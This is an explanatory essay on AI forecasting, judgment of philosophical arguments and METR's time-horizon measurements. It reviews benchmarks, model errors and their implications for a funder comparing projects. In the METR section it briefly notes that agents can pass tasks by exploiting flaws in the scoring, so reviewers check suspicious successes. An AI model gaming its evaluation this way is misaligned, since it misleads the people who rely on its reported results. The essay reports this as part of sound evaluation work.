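Researchers can replay a computer game, though they cannot replay history without Project B. The Forecasting Research Institute uses *Freeciv*, a free clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which players build and defend empires. A researcher can save a game, continue it from that point many times, and count how often each outcome occurs. They can then return to the saved game, change only one thing, such as the size of one player's army, and replay it the same number of times. Because the two sets of games are otherwise identical at the start, any consistent difference between them is an effect of the change.

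The researcher can therefore compare a model's causal forecast with the actual effect, and see whether the model does worse on causal questions than on ordinary and conditional questions about the same game. Alexander points out that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but that the gap between the types of question may be similar in both. This is plausible but untested. A game has fixed rules, whereas much of the difficulty with Project B is knowing which causes matter at all. Very small effects would also be impractical to measure, since detecting a change of 0.02 percentage points in a 2% risk would take about 4 million replays of each version.

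### When growth does not last

The institute has also used *Freeciv* to study long-range forecasts, without changing anything in the games. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave 28 models a written report on a game in progress and asked about outcomes such as the players' future wealth, territory and population. Some questions were yes-or-no. Others asked for a range of values, from one the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below to one it had a 10% chance of exceeding. The researchers then used a rank correlation to check whether models that do better on general benchmarks also forecast better. The correlation is +1 if stronger models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse.

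Stronger models did better on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) and gave better ranges for the near future (+0.67), but they gave worse ranges at the longest horizon (−0.42, 95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.02).

The two kinds of question can give opposite results because a yes-or-no score uses only one threshold. Suppose an outbreak has reached 10,000 cases, and two models both give a 60% chance that it will pass 20,000. The high end of the range is 50,000 cases for the first model and 5 million for the second. If the outbreak stops at 15,000, both get the same Brier score, although a health agency that relied on the second model might have prepared for 100 times as many cases as one that relied on the first. Merrill and colleagues scored the ranges with a measure that in effect adds up Brier scores over every possible threshold, so it also penalizes the 5 million estimate.

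The stronger models erred mostly at the high end. They recognized growth better but then extended it too far. To find the cause, the researchers simulated epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until a public health measure brought them down. Models saw only the rising phase, and the stronger ones forecast worse (−0.62). When growth was linear before a similar drop, the stronger ones forecast better (+0.61). The problem therefore comes from accelerating growth that later reverses, not from sudden drops alone.

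The most convincing real-world test is the one on measles in the United States before the vaccine, because the researchers included all 1,339 seasons with adequate data. Stronger models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). The same pattern appeared for COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but the researchers chose those cases because the growth trend had broken, so the cases don't show how often the problem arises. The pattern did not appear for influenza, which grows less explosively.

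Background knowledge did not reliably help. Stronger models forecast COVID-19 better when they knew the country and start date, but similar information made no difference for hyperinflation. In one forecast of Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilize prices, but it still followed the trend and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high.

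These tests are harder on the models than normal use is. In the epidemic and price tests, the models mostly saw bare numbers and did little reasoning before answering. The strongest model tested was Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. More reasoning may not help, though, because the pattern in the game was stronger among models that reasoned by default (−0.56). The high estimates were also closer to the truth in the seasons when measles did surge, so someone preparing for the worst might accept a few false alarms. But a funder comparing B with A would overpay for B if the model exaggerated the size of a typical pandemic.

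### Probabilities that do not add up

The chances that a project succeeds and that it fails should add up to 100%. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the two numbers separately in 60 everyday, business, health and policy scenarios. The average total was above 100% for 14 of the models, including GPT-5.4 at 110% and GLM-4.7-flash, the worst, at almost 117%. It was about 95% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

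Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism and a total below it as pessimism, but the same total can result from either. A model that assigns 70% to success and 40% to failure scores +10, and so does one that assigns 40% to success and 70% to failure. A high total may come from optimism, from pessimism, or from overrating whatever outcome the question mentions. The study does show that a model's answer depends on whether it is asked about success or failure, by about 10 points for GPT-5.4. That is 500 times the 0.02 points on which the choice between A and B depends.

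The inconsistency disappeared when the scenario stated the relevant base rate, so the models can repeat a probability they are given but have trouble working one out. A warning about optimism removed only about a third of GPT-5.4's error. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after the developers' later training and found that the total fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. A user can partly correct the problem by asking for the probabilities of both success and failure, then averaging the two estimates they give for success. If a model gives success 70% and failure 40%, the second answer implies 60% for success, and the average is 65%.

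Forecasting systems that search the web are also inconsistent. For example, a candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1%, but a system that answers the two questions separately may give the larger margin a higher probability. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-5.1 system on ForecastBench questions and on logically related questions written by another model. When the system forecast an event and its opposite, the average squared error was 0.047, which means the sum of the two probabilities typically missed 100% by about 22 points.

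It's easy to make forecasts on related questions consistent, but this can make them less accurate, because you can't tell from the arithmetic which forecast was wrong. Yuan and colleagues trained a small language model to read the forecasting system's reasoning on all the related questions and then revise the forecasts together.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Reduction in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|
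| Revising forecasts together, using the reasoning | 9.3% better | 83–86% |
| Averaging ten runs of the same question | 6.6% better | 42–53% |
| Adjusting the numbers until they fit | 2.8% better | 100% |
| Asking a language model to reconcile them, without training | 4.0% worse | 100% |

Without the written reasoning, the trained model improved the Brier score by only 2.7%. The method's success suggests that contradictions help identify questions on which the system overlooked something. The method covers only opposites, complete sets of alternatives, and events that imply one another. It does not check whether a forecast of B's effect fits with the forecasts of its causes. Consistency is also not enough for the funder, because two analysts can both be perfectly consistent even if one puts the chance of a pandemic at 1% and the other at 3%.

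### What people in power will do

Many strategic questions depend on the decisions of a few people. Project B may achieve nothing unless governments cooperate, and the funder's money is wasted if another foundation was about to pay. Liptay and colleagues at FutureSearch examined how well AI agents judge such decisions, using questions about events between October and December 2025. For each question, the agents could search about 10,000 web pages saved beforehand. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate single agent, with a Brier score of 0.131, against 0.151 for GPT-5.4.

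FutureSearch also built a more accurate system, which scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus. Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of Opus's forecasts. About half were its worst by score, and the rest were those that fell furthest behind the better system. The experts considered most of the 130 high quality but found significant reasoning errors in 24.

Some of these errors came from taking leaders at their word. In October 2025, the president of a Nigerian university staff union said during a two-week warning strike that the next phase would be "total". Opus gave a 72% chance of a new strike lasting at least a week. It had read that the union would first meet to decide, but left this out of its final analysis. The better system gave 30%, noting that talks were progressing and that the union usually gave the government some weeks after a warning strike. The union suspended its strike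 and later signed an agreement.

In other cases, Opus missed a motive that nobody had stated outright. It gave a 30% chance that Brazil's lower house would pass a long-delayed environmental bill by year-end. It ran 17 searches, mostly on the bill's number and status, and never considered that Brazil was about to host the COP30 climate summit. The better system gave 70% because of the summit, and the bill passed 12 days before COP30 opened. FutureSearch's *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* describes a similar mistake about American road safety grants. Opus took slow processing as a sign that the government would not announce them by year-end. FutureSearch argues that officials had reason to hold the grants for one large announcement, which came on December 23.

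Opus also relied too heavily on base rates after circumstances had changed. Merrill and colleagues found almost the opposite error in the models they studied, which followed a recent trend and gave too little weight to how such trends usually end.

The review does not show how common these errors are. The experts looked only at poor forecasts, so they would have missed cases in which Opus was right for the wrong reason. The benchmark also contains many questions about politics. The comparison with a better system reduces hindsight bias but doesn't eliminate it, because when one system forecasts 30% and another forecasts 70%, the outcome determines which forecast looks sensible.

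Forecasts may improve when a system emphasizes how they could turn out wrong. This was among the three most prominent features of the better system's reasoning in 38% of cases, compared with 10% for Opus, though part of the difference may come from the format the better system had to write in. FutureSearch recommends that ordinary users ask a model to list everyone's motives, so that they can add any it missed.

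### Did forecasters fail on AI progress?

Forecasts of AI progress are an important test because many priorities depend on them, including which research can wait until AI can do it. Good general forecasters have a poor recent record on this subject. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous math problems, each with a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had solved only one since the prizes began in 2000. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours.

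In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) sees this kind of miss as part of a pattern. Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, as did Todd, and mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, by a little. Alexander agrees that forecasting techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail for AI, and that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

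Some experts told Alexander that there is no problem. A single miss is indeed weak evidence, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But someone who had said 40% would have given the actual outcome eight times the probability, so the result still favors that person's view of AI by eight to one.

The wording of a question can also make a forecast look worse than it was. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 2030 and 2040. In the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains why he gave 2%, 40% and 80%. He gave only 2% for 2027 because the question required official recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which waits at least two years after publication. Under that rule, a proof from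 September 2026 cannot count before September 2028, so Mayland's 2% will probably look excellent. If the 5% question had a similar rule, the 5% was a better forecast than it seems.

The rule doesn't explain everything. For 2030, the median forecast was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters, half of Mayland's figure. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, and Mayland gave his remark a lot of weight. A rival company did it about 20 months after he spoke. Judging whether to believe an executive was as important here as knowing mathematics, and Opus got that kind of judgment wrong in Nigeria.

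The best argument against a systematic failure is that forecasts about AI are not independent. If AI as a whole improves faster than expected, forecasts about coding, mathematics and science will all miss in the same direction, so a long list of misses may reflect a single surprise. The most optimistic group will then look the most skilled, whether or not it had better reasons. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an earlier check with a different result, compared AI researchers' predictions for 32 milestones with what had happened six years later. Its broadest conclusion was that the predictions had been "just right".

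Todd's comparison suggests that the recent surprise was at least partly avoidable, since AI experts and company leaders forecast the same events more accurately. A funder has reason to worry whether or not it was avoidable, because if one mistaken assumption about AI affects every forecast, averaging more forecasters or spreading money over more projects gives little protection. There is no simple correction either, since trusting growth trends more would have improved recent forecasts of AI but made the long-range forecasts of measles worse.

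## Can AI judge arguments when no answer can be checked?

AI models judge arguments whose conclusions can't be checked fairly well, but in the available tests their ratings differ from experts' ratings more than experts' ratings differ from each other. Models also tend to accept weak objections that experts reject. The tests depend on the opinions of a small group of researchers, and they measure how well a model grades single arguments, whereas a funder must weigh many arguments to make a decision.

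Forecasts about pandemics or AI progress eventually turn out right or wrong, even if it takes decades, but some questions that determine priorities can never be checked this way. Suppose the funder in the earlier example also considers Project C, which would spend the $10 million keeping 40 million hens out of cages for a year. Project A would save 2,000 people, and if each lives another 50 healthy years, A is worth 100,000 healthy human years. With these invented numbers, C equals A if a hen's year outside a cage is worth 1/400 of a healthy human year. At 1/100, C is worth four times as much as A, and at 1/4,000 only a tenth as much. Biologists can study how hens respond to pain, but no experiment will show how much that pain should count against a human life.

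### What makes a question conceptual

How much a hen's pain should count is a conceptual question, meaning one that people can debate but have no agreed method for settling. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these questions with empirical ones, such as whether a chemical causes cancer. Scientists may not know whether it does, but they agree on how to find out.

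Many subjects contain both kinds of question. Mathematicians can prove that no voting system satisfies a certain set of rules, but which rules a fair election needs is a conceptual question. In prioritization, demographers can estimate how many people will be alive in 2200, but not how much those people's interests should count today. Another conceptual question is whether it is bad if people who could have existed never do. Someone who thinks it is will care far more about preventing human extinction than someone with a "person-affecting" view, on which an act can be bad only if it is bad for somebody.

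### Grading arguments instead of conclusions

Nobody knows the right answers to these questions, so testers can't score a model on its answers. Cooper and colleagues instead score models on how well they judge arguments. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques.

People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether a particular argument is any good. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the theory that the best action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob could object that people's moral intuitions also depend on how a result comes about, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amount of well-being is infinite. Nobody can prove whether Alice is right, but both objections are reasonable. If Alice has said that she is only discussing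 finite cases, however, the objection about infinity becomes almost irrelevant. Arguments are therefore easier to grade in context. Cooper and colleagues point out that few of the big debates in philosophy have ended, but that both sides often agree on which arguments are important.

The dataset has grown since the paper. The 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 positions, with 1,458 ratings. The version used for the 2026 scores has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. The positions come from sources such as books, blogs and philosophy coursework, and their topics include ethics, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the 2025 version.

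### One argument and two critiques

Philosophers have long argued about whether facts about the world can ever prove how people ought to act. One of the texts in LMCA contains a supposed proof that they can. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look like factual claims, but the conclusion is a moral claim.

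According to a weak critique of this text, the proof fails because the premise about Aunt Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports what she believes. The premise could be true even if nobody had any moral obligations, just as people can believe in ghosts when there are none. Three experts rated the critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, on a scale from 0 to 1.

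A strong critique shows that the other premise contains a hidden moral claim. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The same experts rated this critique between 0.95 and 1.

Both critiques conclude that the proof fails, and they begin with almost the same words, so a judge has to follow the reasoning to tell them apart. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave the weak critique 0.9. It wrote that the premise only described a belief, but also that the premise "smuggles in normative content". Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches the wrong verdict after little reasoning. When they put examples of rated critiques in the prompt, models reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these mistakes.

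| Dimension | What the raters assess | Weak critique, experts | Weak critique, Opus 4 | Strong critique, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0–0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0–0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it means | 1 | 1 | 0.9–1 |
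| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1 |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that a critique refutes. Suppose the position is that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance and that either one would lead to Z, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X completely would lower the chance of Z to 50%, a third less, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the attack only halves the chance of X, its strength is 0.5 and it refutes a sixth of the position.

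The rubric gives no credit for appeals to authority, such as pointing out that most philosophers reject a view. Generic complaints, for example that a text does not justify its claims, should usually score zero too.

### How close are models to the experts?

The 2025 paper measures a model's error as a weighted average of the gaps between its ratings and an expert's. If the expert can understand the critique, the weights are 0.5 for the overall rating, 0.2 for centrality times strength, 0.1 each for correctness and clarity, and 0.05 each for the other two. Measured against the ratings of Emery Cooper, the main rater, Opus 4's error on the weak critique was 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73, one of its worst results. Its average error was 0.242, compared with 0.211 for GPT-5, the best model at the time.

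Other experts came closer than GPT-5 to Cooper's ratings. On the 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, Oesterheld's average error was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208. Two more colleagues had average errors of 0.151 and 0.159 on the critiques that each had in common with Cooper, compared with 0.211 and 0.204 for GPT-5. GPT-5's error was about 30–50% larger than these experts' errors.

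The researchers also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques. Four to six people rated each one independently, then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. GPT-5's ratings differed from the final average by 0.169, while the experts' initial ratings differed by 0.081 to 0.127. This comparison somewhat favors the experts, because each of them contributed to the final average and could try to persuade the others.

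In these tests, models that reasoned at length before answering did no better overall than models that answered directly, perhaps because developers had trained their reasoning mainly on mathematics and code. But Metaculus found that more reasoning improved forecasting in every pair of models it tested.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

LMCA, the argument test, makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues published in August 2026. ACCoRD and DTBench make up 20% each. A model that guesses at random scores 0, and the ceiling is about 91, as explained earlier.

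The best model as of August 10, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 (± 2.1), about 17 points below that ceiling. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and this result predates Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5 on this index, even though it was Anthropic's top model on many other benchmarks.

#### ACCoRD

ACCoRD tests whether a model's opinions on conceptual questions are consistent. One of its rules is that the probability of both A and B cannot exceed the probability of A. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance that future people's interests matter as much as those of people alive today. If another copy of the model gives a 40% chance that this is true *and* that animals' interests matter equally too, at least one of the answers is wrong, because both claims can't be true unless the first one is.

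The full dataset has nearly 14,000 such tests of 18 types, all written by models. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked themselves. Some require probabilities and others an order of preference.

Yuan and colleagues found that forecasting systems also contradict themselves, but the outcome eventually shows which forecast was better. On a conceptual question, a contradiction may be the only mistake that anyone can prove. Cooper and colleagues argue that people should not, by default, trust a model's reasoning on questions where it contradicts itself. The best scores on ACCoRD are still well below 100. As with forecasts, consistency is not enough, since a model that always gave animals no weight could get a perfect score.

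#### DTBench

DTBench covers decision theory, the study of how to make rational choices. Its questions are about situations where someone can predict a model's behavior, or where the model interacts with copies of itself. The best-known case of this kind is Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has filled two boxes, one open and one closed. A player can take only the closed box or both. The open box contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

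Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under evidential decision theory, the player should consider what each choice would reveal about the contents of the closed box. Players who take only that box average $990,000 and those who take both average $11,000, so the player should take only the closed box. Under causal decision theory, the player should take both, because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes and taking both always adds $1,000.

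Philosophers still disagree about which decision theory is right, but what each theory recommends can be calculated. DTBench separates these two kinds of question, with 407 that have objectively correct answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes, such as which boxes it would recommend taking. Only the 407 count toward the index, and Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Epoch AI puts random guessing at 40%, so if the index rises evenly from 0 at that level to 100 for a perfect score, 98% is about 97 points.

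This near-perfect result on DTBench, the part of the index with correct answers, raises the overall score, so the overall score should impress a funder less. If Opus 5 did about as well as Fable 5 on DTBench, it must have averaged only about 68 on LMCA and ACCoRD together, where the combined ceiling is about 89. Most of the models' remaining gap is in these two parts, which have no correct answers.

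### Do models accept too many objections?

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used LMCA as one of five tests of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, before the model's release. Two months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence on what public models can do. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, but does not give the size of the gap. METR may well have used LMCA for this test too. If so, the test does not independently confirm the earlier results. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that judgment tasks are only a small part of the update. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much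 harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Evidence from a different group of experts shows one way models go wrong. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) tested models on a method philosophers have used since Plato. One person proposes a definition, another looks for a case it gets wrong, and the first tries to repair it. In the *Republic*, for example, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying one's debts, and Socrates asks whether it would be just to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone mad. People test moral principles for setting priorities in much the same way. Someone who proposes always saving the most lives in expectation might have to say whether that includes betting everything on a one-in-a-billion chance.

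Drucker and Mahowald gave Claude Opus 4.5 simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as friend, game and lying. One copy of the model wrote a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students then judged 60 of the counterexamples, as did Opus. On average the human experts accepted 32% of them, while Opus accepted 60%.

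Opus and all five experts agreed in some cases. For example, they all accepted that a stressed professional poker player disproves the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun", since poker is still a game. But Opus also accepted children's make-believe as a counterexample to a later definition that required rules, while four of the five experts rejected it because they don't consider make-believe without rules a game. Opus supported its view by mentioning developmental psychologists and game theorists, the sort of appeal to authority that earns no credit in LMCA. Some readers may still agree with Opus, as the fifth expert did.

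Comparing Opus with each expert separately gives 300 pairs of verdicts. Opus accepted about 88% of the counterexamples that the expert accepted, but also about 47% of those that the expert rejected. Across these pairs, the expert rejected slightly more than half of the counterexamples that Opus accepted. Opus may have been especially lenient here because another copy of Opus had written the counterexamples.

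Opus was better at judging which counterexamples were stronger. Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Opus scored between 0.23 and 0.46 with individual experts, while pairs of experts scored between 0.10 and 0.38. Opus differed from the experts mainly in accepting objections more readily.

A high score on LMCA would not rule out this problem, because the score measures only how well a model's ratings correlate with the experts' average ratings. A model that rated every critique 0.3 too high could still get a perfect score. A funder who wants to find flaws in a plan would probably do better to ask a model for the most serious objections than to ask whether each objection is valid.

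### Whose judgment do the scores reflect?

LMCA depends heavily on one rater, Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the 2025 version and 1,445 of the 1,461 in the later one. The later version has 2,140 ratings in total, so at most 679 critiques have more than one. For over half of the critiques, then, the experts' "average" is one person's rating, nearly always Cooper's. A model could score well partly by sharing Cooper's views.

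The researchers reply that other experts largely agree with Cooper, as the comparisons with GPT-5 show. In the test with 52 critiques, many large disagreements arose because people had interpreted a text differently, and discussion reduced nearly all of them to a gap of 0.3 or less. Raters were told to change their ratings only for substantive reasons, not just because others disagreed. In one case, raters came to agree closely on the strength of a critique although they held opposite views about its conclusion. In 2025 the researchers said they would probably collect more second opinions. They have done so, but the dataset has grown faster, so the number of additional ratings per critique fell from 0.53 in the 2025 version to 0.46 in the later one.

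All six raters worked on the project or helped with it, so they may agree because they share assumptions, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have given different results.

Even this group could not settle some disagreements about values. In one text, the author argues that poverty does not make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. A critic compares a person born without legs with one whose legs the government removed at birth, and finds it odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while three colleagues gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. In another text, the author proposes that the state should mix ethnic groups evenly across districts, relocating families if necessary. One objection is that people have a right to choose where they live.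 Its overall ratings ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because the raters disagreed about how far the author had already taken this objection into account.

A similar difficulty arose with a critique based on a person-affecting view. The original text compares selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child with deafening a newborn. On a person-affecting view the cases differ, because the deaf child would not otherwise have existed and so is not worse off. Many people find this convincing at first, but philosophers know of serious problems with person-affecting views, and the raters did not always agree on how much to mark a critique down for them. A funder deciding how much to spend on future generations faces the same dispute, so expert ratings may be least reliable on some of the arguments that matter most for prioritization.

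### Could a model score well for the wrong reasons?

A critique's style can indicate its quality. In the 2025 dataset, the long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong, while a disproportionate share of those by models were weak. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could do well just by noticing such patterns. The human raters did not see who had written a critique, but they could often guess when a model had, which may also have influenced their ratings.

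The researchers' method of choosing model-written critiques may reduce this problem. They had models write a large number, asked their best AI judges to rate them, and picked many on which the judges disagreed. They also included some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not the judges were right. Style is probably a weaker clue to quality among these critiques, because models wrote all of them and some are good. The data is not public, so developers are less likely to train on the answers by accident.

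The expert ratings may also have moved toward the AI judges' opinions, because Cooper rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the best AI judges and sometimes changed them. In the test with 52 critiques, though, Cooper's impression was that seeing the AI ratings added little to the benefit of checking a second time.

A better judge might not get a higher score on LMCA. If a model noticed a flaw that every expert had missed, its rating would differ from theirs and its score would fall. LMCA can therefore show that a model is approaching the experts' level, but not that it has passed it.

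### From grading arguments to reaching a decision

Grading arguments is also a different skill from producing them, and the index measures only grading. To test production, Cooper and colleagues ask one model to write a new critique of a text and a second model to rate it, using the experts' ratings of earlier critiques of the same text as examples. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, and they hope to add such a test to the index.

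Drucker and Mahowald's results suggest that models soon run out of good objections. By Opus's own lenient standard, 69% of its opening counterexamples were valid, but only 17–30% of those from the sixth round on were. Some decline is natural, because a better definition is harder to attack. But in a longer, 50-round experiment with a mix of older models, the definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average and stopped becoming more accurate after about two rounds. The models seem to have kept adding clauses to fix problems that did not exist. Showing them the earlier rounds didn't help. Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the same game, so it is unclear how much better philosophers would do over a similar number of rounds.

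Even if a model produced and graded arguments as well as an expert, a funder would still have to decide how much weight to give hens relative to people. One argument for a low weight is that hens have much simpler minds, and one argument against is that pain may be just as bad for an animal that can't reflect on it. An expert might rate both arguments at 0.5, but no formula turns those ratings into a weight of 1/400 or 1/100. Cooper and colleagues assume that judging arguments well helps people reach better conclusions, noting that people usually form views on philosophical questions by considering arguments. The assumption is plausible, but LMCA does not test whether the models that grade arguments best also reach the best conclusions, and it is hard to see how any test could when nobody knows which conclusions are right.

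Models are more dependable when the funder supplies the values. Their results on decision theory suggest they can work out what a given theory implies, even if they cannot settle which theory is correct. For example, a model could calculate which of the three projects is best at each possible weighting of hens and future people, but the funder would still have to choose the weights.

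## How long a project can an AI agent carry out on its own?

The best AI agents now succeed about half the time on well-defined software tasks that would take a skilled person a full working week. They dependably complete only much shorter tasks in the everyday work of the companies that build them, where success is harder to check. There is no comparable measurement for strategic research.

Models can grade single arguments about hens and future people, but the funder needs a comparison of whole projects, which has to stay consistent over months of work. METR's measurements of time horizons are the best evidence on whether agents can do this.

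### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR introduced the measure in March 2025, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If two people needed one hour and four hours, that would be two hours (the square root of 1 × 4).

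The AI agents get the same instructions and generally the same tools, and a program scores their work. Each agent attempts every task six times. Reviewers then check suspicious successes, because an agent can pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original formula as

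ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the human time and p is the agent's chance of success, so p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α. The larger β is, the faster the odds fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two lowers the odds by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. The 50% horizon is the length at which the odds are even, which is where log₂(t) = α ÷ β.

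Suppose t is in hours, α is 2.08 and β is 0.693. Then α ÷ β is 3, and the 50% horizon is 2³, or eight hours. With this β, the odds of success double each time the task's length halves. They are 1 to 1 at eight hours, 2 to 1 at four hours and 4 to 1 at two hours. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so this agent's 80% horizon is only two hours.

The gap was even wider for GPT-5, a model from August 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's original estimates of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. If the same ratio holds for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon is about seven hours. Its 99% horizon on the same curve would be less than ten minutes, but that is only an extrapolation, because METR doesn't measure 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort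 the result.

### What a one-week horizon leaves out

A one-week horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents that succeed are typically several times faster. The agent's chance of success also varies across one-week tasks instead of being 50% on each. For example, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

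Trying again therefore helps less than it would if attempts were independent. With independent attempts and a 50% chance of success on each, two attempts would produce at least one success 75% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and even odds on the mixed third of tasks, a second attempt would raise the chance of success only from 50% to about 58%. Nguyen and Fithian found a similar pattern across METR's data. When an agent made several attempts at a task, all of them had the same result in 83% of cases, while a simple version of the formula predicts about 60%.

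The people in METR's tests are also less familiar with the project than most employees would be. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A task that takes them a week might take an experienced colleague two days, so an agent that can do it has not necessarily done a week of the colleague's work.

An agent also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By this standard, screening 5,000 studies for relevance would be a short task for the funder, even if it took an assistant months. Repeatedly fixing a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem, is closer to what METR means by a long task.

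METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other fields, such as self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths can differ greatly between fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so the same model might manage days of work in one field and minutes in another.

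### From minutes to a working week

METR's current figures come from the update that Kinniment and colleagues published on November 20, 2026. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

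The earlier estimates show how quickly horizons have grown and how uncertain the recent ones are. All but the last come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
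| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the old set had too few tasks hard enough to establish the limit of what it could do. Cotra, who works at METR, counted 19 software tasks of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

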